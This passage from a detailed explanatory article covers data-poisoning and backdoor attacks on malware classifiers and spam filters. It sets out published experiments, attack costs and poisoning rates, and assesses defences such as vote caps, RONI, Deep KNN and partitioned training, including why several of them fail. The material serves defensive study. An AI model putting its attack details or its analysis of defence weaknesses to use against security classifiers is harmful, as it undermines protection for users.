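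The attack was much weaker when it was limited to these 17 features and poisoned 1 percent of the training set. LightGBM still detected 56 percent of the marked malware in one test of the independent method, and 83 percent with the combined method, whose pattern blends in best with harmless software. Poisoning 2 percent of the training set made the attack about as effective as the unrestricted version had been at 1 percent.

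The edited files also had to keep working. Severi and colleagues took 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, added each classifier's pattern and ran the edited files in a test environment. They could not add the patterns to some programs, mostly because the files already exceeded the size the pattern required. All the edited harmless programs kept their harmless label. Among the malware, 61 to 66 percent still behaved maliciously. The researchers estimated that an attacker could use up to 75 percent of the harmless programs found on a scanning service, but only 47 percent of the malware.

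An attacker who writes his own malware can design it to include the pattern, so losing half of the malware is less of a problem for him. He could do the same with the harmless programs, whose only purpose is to get into the training set.

For Android apps, the experimenters' only change was to add entries to the manifest, the file where an app lists the hardware and permissions it needs. This was a cautious choice, because an app that requests one more permission normally still works. It may partly explain the weaker result, although the sparse Android data also made the attack harder.

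### Would it work against an antivirus company?

The attack first requires uploaded files to reach a training set. Severi and colleagues write that security companies often train on files from public scanning services, because they need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled examples and find it especially hard to collect enough varieties of harmless software. Two of the researchers worked at the security company FireEye during the research, which gives their account some weight. But they do not name a vendor that trains on uploads without screening them, and they note that companies may add files from their own vetted collections. They attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, not a commercial product.

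The number of files needed may be a greater obstacle. One percent of a training set of 100 million is a million programs, whereas Microsoft counted about 2,300 crafted files in the two waves of 2013. An editing tool can mark a million programs automatically, but the attacker must also upload them unnoticed. A smaller share might be enough in a larger training set if few other files resemble the marked ones, as with rare words in SpamBayes. The EMBER experiments did not test this, because they varied the poisoned share but not the size of the training set.

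Labelling is less of an obstacle than in most poisoning attacks, because the engines only have to recognise harmless programs as harmless. When Severi and colleagues scanned their marked programs with products from ESET and Norton, adding the pattern did not change any harmless verdict. Attackers can sometimes control the labels too, although Severi and colleagues considered this impossible. Whoever made the 2013 files got several vendors to flag clean programs. An attacker could also upload new malware that no engine recognises yet, and some vendors might store it as harmless until the verdicts changed. Either method would give the attacker false labels as well as a pattern.

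The attacker also needs to know which features the classifier uses. Severi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, although they think the structure of program files makes some features easy to guess. Knowing the classifier matters less. When they used a different classifier to build a pattern of editable features, LightGBM detected 55 percent of the marked malware and EmberNN 57 percent. Their weakest attacker worked with a different classifier and a fifth of the training data, and could use only the editable features. His pattern, built with the combined method, lowered detection by about 11 percentage points when 1 percent of the training set was poisoned, and by about 40 points at 4 percent.

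An attacker with this much knowledge might prefer evasion, since researchers had already evaded a commercial malware classifier without touching its training data. Poisoning takes more work at the start and brings no benefit until the vendor retrains and releases the classifier, but one pattern can then hide many different pieces of malware. The malware would still have to get past the product's other checks. Severi and colleagues attacked only classifiers that examine a file without running it, and left those that also observe behaviour to later research.

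The experiments did not test whether the backdoor would survive retraining on later files. If a vendor keeps its old examples and adds three times as many clean ones, the poisoned share falls from 1 percent to 0.25 percent. That share still hid more than half of the marked malware in the unrestricted LightGBM test. If the vendor discards old examples, the attacker has to keep uploading poisoned files.

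Successful attacks could also undo the backdoor. Once customers or analysts identify some of the attacker's malware by other means, the vendor can add it to the training set with the correct label. The pattern then appears in both malware and harmless programs in the training set, which makes it a weaker sign of either. How soon this happens depends on how much marked malware the vendor catches and how often it retrains the classifier.

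## Defences against poisoned reports and samples

A service that trains a classifier on public submissions can screen the submissions, test the classifier before release, or limit the harm from any single error the classifier learns. For services that train on user reports, Bursztein recommended preventing any small group from supplying a large part of the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and releasing the new one only if it classifies a curated set of examples correctly.

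### Capping each account's votes

A provider can limit each user's influence by accepting only a fixed number of examples from them or by giving each further example less weight. Suppose a spammer controls 2,000 accounts and casts 50 "not spam" votes from each. If the training data also contains 900,000 honest votes, the spammer's 100,000 votes make up 10 percent of the total. Counting at most five votes per account would leave the spammer with 10,000 votes, or about 1 percent, provided that few honest users cast more than five.

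A declining weight works about as well. If an account's first vote counts in full, its second as a half, its third as a third and so on, 50 votes add up to about 4.5, and the spammer's accounts have a combined weight of about 9,000. When an honest user rescues a sixth message, that vote still has some weight under this scheme but none under the cap.

The spammer can respond by buying more accounts. To get 100,000 votes past a cap of five per account, he needs 20,000 accounts, which would cost about $2,000 instead of $200 at Hearn's 2014 price for Gmail accounts. Bursztein noticed that a related defence, limiting how often one account or IP address can test a system, also encourages criminals to create fake accounts and hijack computers. He thought such limits had done much to create the black market in both.

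The cap does nothing against a spammer who already has enough accounts, so finding those accounts matters more than limiting each one's votes. If 1.1 million accounts, the number the Yahoo study detected, each cast one vote alongside the 900,000 honest votes, they account for 55 percent of the total without any account exceeding the limit. If the provider finds and ignores 90 percent of these accounts, their share falls to 11 percent, and if it finds 99 percent, to about 1 percent.

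A cap on each account's total votes also does little to protect any single decision. In the earlier example of a campaign from ten IP addresses, 2,000 accounts voted for all ten, and each address drew 100 honest complaints. With a cap of five votes per account, the spammer can still cast 1,000 votes for each address, ten times the number of complaints.

Bursztein warned against giving too much weight to the mistakes that users report, as Gmail's older reputation score had deliberately done. He also advised providers to check whether complaints against a sender are authentic.

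Vendors have more trouble applying a cap to uploaded files, because someone who uploads through Tor, as the 2013 attacker did, gives them no stable identity by which to count uploads.

### Testing a new model before release

A dark launch, as Bursztein calls it, runs the new classifier on live traffic alongside the old one, but only the old one's decisions take effect. Engineers can then examine the messages that the two classify differently. If false votes have caused the new filter to classify a pill spam campaign as legitimate, the campaign's messages should be among them, because the old filter sends them to junk and the new one would send them to the inbox. A provider can also replay past traffic through the new classifier or let it handle a small fraction of current traffic.

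When the two classifiers disagree, someone has to look at the messages to see which is right, because retraining on honest data changes decisions too. A patient attacker might also keep each change too small to prompt a check. If a provider retrains daily and accepts any change that affects less than 0.1 percent of messages, false votes could shift almost 3 percent of decisions in a month. Comparing the new classifier with one from a month earlier would reveal a shift of that size.

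Comparing the old and new classifiers does not help against a backdoor like Severi and colleagues' until the attacker uses it. The two will agree as long as no malware with the chosen pattern is in circulation.

Bursztein's third measure, the curated test set or "golden dataset", can also miss poisoning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, changed a few bytes in malicious and harmless programs so that antivirus engines gave the wrong verdict. They then trained eight malware detectors partly on altered copies with those wrong labels. In the main test with 13 engines, the detectors misclassified 92 percent of the 60 original programs the researchers targeted. But the detectors' average score on ordinary test files, which combined precision with the share of malware found, never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points.

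A test set can catch such an attack only if it includes the targeted programs or close relatives. A vendor can guess many likely targets for false positives, because popular programs are the obvious choice, but it cannot test on malware that nobody has written yet.

Software makers can help fill the gap on the harmless side. VirusTotal (2018) described Monitor, a service that lets them upload their own programs to private storage. VirusTotal regularly rescans the programs with the latest signatures and helps resolve false positives with participating vendors. Repeated scans are needed because a vendor can add a faulty signature after a program's release. The service would have suited the makers of the printer software that Microsoft wrongly flagged in 2013. However, it checks for errors in signatures that vendors have already written, so it mainly shortens the damage rather than preventing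 it.

### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

In their 2008 study of SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues tested two defences of their own. One of them, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how much harm a message would do before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the mail the filter already has.
2. Train the filter on the 20 messages, then train it again with the new message added, and compare the errors on the 50.
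3. Repeat this with five random draws and average the results.
4. Discard the new message if it does too much harm.

The researchers tried RONI on seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. It rejected every attack message and none of the ordinary spam. Each attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message made it misjudge 4.4 more.

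The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is fairly narrow, and it was measured with attack messages that contained whole dictionaries. An attacker could send more messages with fewer words in each, so that none did enough harm for RONI to reject it. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned larger ones.

RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because nothing like the targeted message may be among the 50 test messages.

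False "not spam" votes would probably pass RONI for the same reason, since a vote for one pill campaign has little effect on how the filter classifies other mail. They could also corrupt the test, because RONI takes the labels of its test messages from the filter's existing mail. If spammers have already mislabelled part of a campaign there, another false vote for that campaign would appear to improve the filter. A provider could avoid this by testing on messages that its own staff had labelled.

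The method also takes a lot of computation for a large provider, because it requires five extra training runs for every message. That is practical for SpamBayes and sets of 20 messages, but much less so for a neural network trained on millions.

### Moving the thresholds

The other defence adjusts the score thresholds that SpamBayes uses to classify messages as legitimate, unsure or spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it also tends to raise those of spam. If legitimate messages still score lower than spam, new thresholds can separate them again.

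Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the mail, scored the other half, and used those scores to set two thresholds. Spam that scores below a threshold and legitimate mail that scores above it are on the wrong side. They set the lower threshold so that spam made up 5 or 10 percent of the messages on the wrong side, and the upper threshold so that it made up 95 or 90 percent.

With these thresholds, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam in the experiment, however strong the attack, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker supplied only 1 percent of the messages, so the user would have to sort nearly all of the spam by hand. Nelson and colleagues call both defences successful in their conclusion, which overstates how well this one worked.

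Adjusting thresholds would not help much against attacks on a single message or campaign, because it does not change how messages rank by score. A focused attack raises one legitimate message's score into the range of spam, and false votes lower one spam campaign's score into the range of legitimate mail.

### Microsoft's changes after 2013

Batchelder and Jia report that after the crafted clean files arrived, Microsoft changed its systems to try to recognize such files automatically and cover them only with static signatures. Microsoft also strengthened these signatures to require a matching SHA-1 hash.

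With both changes, Microsoft's system may still mistake a crafted copy of a printer installer for malware, but the resulting signature matches only that copy, so the genuine installer stays on customers' computers. This limits the damage from a wrong verdict, which none of the defences for spam filters does.

Microsoft could not use such narrow signatures for everything, because malware authors can avoid them by changing a single byte. It still needed to tell crafted clean files from disguised malware. Batchelder and Jia do not explain how the new check worked. Microsoft could have compared each sample with known clean programs, but this would have missed altered copies of programs it did not know.

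Microsoft wanted companies that exchange samples to state where they got them. Everyone who received the 2013 files would then have known that they came from an anonymous upload, and vendors and testers such as AV-Test could have given them little weight. However, the requirement depends on honest partners and does not bind the person who first uploads a file.

Batchelder and Jia also write that Microsoft's automation rules stopped giving "credit" for detections, apparently meaning that another vendor's detection no longer made such a file seem more important. This weakens the incentive to copy. But a blanket rule would discard useful warnings from vendors that had analysed a file themselves. Giving less weight to vendors whose verdicts usually change together, as Zhu and colleagues advise researchers to do, would lose fewer of these warnings.

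The last item on Microsoft's list is a working group of several vendors. The slides do not list its members or show whether it had met, and it is unclear whether the group ever produced common rules.

### Watching telemetry and combining models

In 2013, Microsoft dealt with possibly false telemetry by monitoring it for anomalies. By 2018 it had a more developed system. Parikh and colleagues describe continuous checks on incoming data before training, including the number of examples and their distribution. The team also fixed the proportion of each label in the training data, so a flood of fake harmless files could not raise the proportion of harmless examples, although it could still displace genuine ones.

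Microsoft combined many classifiers that used different features, training data and learning algorithms. A further model, the ensemble, made the final decision from their outputs. When the team tested it by adding ten classifiers with random outputs, the ensemble's detection rate fell from 96.2 to 95.8 percent, and its false positive rate rose from 0.87 to 0.91 percent. In another test, the ensemble withstood the compromise of one classifier when the team allowed 1 percent false positives.

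Random answers are easier to handle than coordinated ones, because a combining model can learn to ignore a classifier that is no better than chance. But an attacker who gets a false label into the shared store of samples could mislead several classifiers in the same direction. The 2017 data are more encouraging on this point, because the additional models removed actual fake traffic from the training data.

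Microsoft also preferred to run many of its models in the cloud. Attackers can test a model on their own computer as often as they like without the vendor noticing, but every test of a cloud model reaches the vendor's servers. This matters for poisoning as well as evasion. Yang and colleagues located the bytes that triggered an engine by overwriting part of a file, scanning it and repeatedly halving the search area. Finding each of these bytes in a one-megabyte file takes about 20 scans. If the engine ran in the cloud, the vendor might notice thousands of nearly identical files arriving.

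Bursztein similarly recommends giving attackers as little feedback as possible and delaying it. VirusTotal cannot easily follow this advice, because people use it to get verdicts immediately.

### VirusTotal's rules on copying

In *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016), VirusTotal told vendors not to copy others' detections without examining the files themselves. It also said they should not automatically use its data as the main reason to block a file or write a signature. New scanners needed certification or independent reviews that met the standards of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body. VirusTotal set up an address for complaints and threatened to end its service to companies that did not comply.

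The best-known part of the change was the requirement to contribute a scanner. According to Softpedia's *VirusTotal Adds Support for CrowdStrike and Invincea Scanners*, most makers of traditional antivirus products had complained that newer competitors used their verdicts while disparaging them in advertisements. CrowdStrike, one of the newer companies, soon added its scanner. Another, Cybereason, joined in November 2017 with a review by the testing company SE Labs (VirusTotal, 2017).

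The requirement made copying less one-sided, but it did not keep planted files out of training data. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told customers that VirusTotal had cut off only the verdicts and would still give subscribers all the file samples. Kaspersky called the new rules right but overdue, and said the "parasites" still had ways around them.

The ban on copying is also hard to enforce, because the best evidence of copying comes from tests with planted files, which VirusTotal also prohibited. Its *Terms of Service* (2021) banned any use of the service to "discredit, or bait any actor in the anti-malware space". The same clause appears in the 2018 terms, in VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021).

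The clause covers both saboteurs and honest testers, but it is more likely to stop the testers, because they publish their names with their results. VirusTotal reserved the right to remove samples but accepted no obligation to monitor uploads.

### Filters for malware training data

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vendor could remove poisoned files before training a classifier. They planted small, well-known malicious files in harmless Android apps. The apps still behaved normally, but an average of about 20 antivirus engines flagged each one. In a simulation with about 40,000 apps, the researchers then tried to make detectors flag the genuine TikTok app by adding slightly altered copies of it, all labelled as malware. Five copies were enough in most runs when the detectors were allowed to wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless apps.

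The Deep KNN defence compares each training example with the *k* examples most similar to it and discards the example if most of those *k* have a different label. The table gives results for *k* = 11, with 100 poisoned copies and detectors set to flag only 0.1 percent of harmless apps. The malware columns show how much the filter worsens malware detection when there is no attack.

| Detector | Malware found, no filter | Malware found, with filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter |
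|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 88% | 73% | 80% | 0% |
| Neural network | 52% | 57% | 30% | 80% |
| Random forest, code sequences | 59% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest, call graphs | 67% | 14% | 100% | 0% |

The filter seems to protect three of the four detectors, but both random forests lost most of their ability to find malware. Part of the protection may come from this loss, because a detector that flags almost nothing will not flag TikTok either. When Lan and colleagues allowed 1 percent false positives, the filter did not lower the attack's success against any of the four.

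Deep KNN fails because the poisoned copies resemble one another. With *k* = 11, it keeps an example if at least six of the 11 nearest neighbours share its label. Seven similar copies with the same false label will therefore all be kept if each has the other six among its 11 nearest neighbours. Deep KNN works best on isolated false labels, such as those from careless users.

Yang and colleagues tested six other defences in 2026. Five of them removed the most suspicious 5 percent of examples from each class, for instance files that were far from the rest of their class or that the detector had trouble learning. In the test with 13 antivirus engines, the defences reduced the attack's average success rate from 92 percent to between 82 and 87 percent. Removing hard-to-learn files gave the best result for a single detector, cutting the success rate against one image-based detector to 55 percent.

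The best defence lowered the attack's success rate to 82 percent, the same rate the researchers measured without any defence when they added 25 altered copies for each target instead of 100. The filters look for examples that stand out, but the poisoned files looked like ordinary programs to the detectors.

The sixth defence divided the training data into five parts, trained a separate detector on each and took a majority vote. The vote is reliable if the attacker has only two files, since those can affect at most two of the five detectors. To guarantee the same protection against 100 files, a vendor would need at least 201 parts. With a training set of roughly 160,000 files, as in this experiment, each detector would learn from only about 800 files.

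Attackers can also adapt to the filters. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026) examines how the values an attacker chooses for a hidden pattern affect the strength of the backdoor and the chance of detection.

Yang and colleagues advise builders of training datasets to record where each file came from, keep public uploads apart from trusted collections, and limit the number or weight of nearly identical files. They have not tested these measures. The last is the counterpart of a vote cap and would have greatly reduced the influence of the altered ransomware on VirusTotal. But the limit would need to be strict, because in their experiment attacks with only five copies per target succeeded 56 percent of the time.

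They also recommend rechecking files when engines disagree or suddenly change their verdicts. This could catch many of the malicious files they altered to look harmless, because the alterations reduced the number of detections on VirusTotal but did not always eliminate them. It would miss a file that fooled every engine from the start.

### What honest contributors lose

Making any of these defences stricter means giving less weight to new or unusual contributions, and the first honest reports of a new attack are both new and unusual. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 reports a new scam and the provider blocks it after 20 reports, or about 20,000 deliveries. If the provider ignores half of the honest reporters because their accounts are new or they have never reported anything before, the scam reaches about 40,000 people before it is blocked.

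RONI could also reject some of the most useful reports. A convincing fake message from a bank uses mostly the same words as the bank's real mail. Training a simple filter on that message as spam may therefore make it worse at recognizing legitimate mail, even though the user's report was correct.

A genuinely new malware sample often looks doubtful because few engines detect it, its label may change within days, and the person who uploads it may be an unknown victim. A vendor that checks all such files more thoroughly will take longer to protect its customers. In 2016, VirusTotal received about 1.2 million files a day, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. A vendor that ran each file for two minutes would need almost 1,700 test machines working around the clock.

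A vendor could avoid public uploads and train only on files from its own customers. It would then learn about an attack only after a customer had encountered it, which would hurt small vendors most.

A provider can avoid some of the delay by acting on a doubtful report before training on it. It could hold similar messages for an hour, or block one exact file, while it looks for other evidence. An attacker could still use false reports to delay a competitor's newsletter, but the hold would expire and the error would not be trained into the next model.
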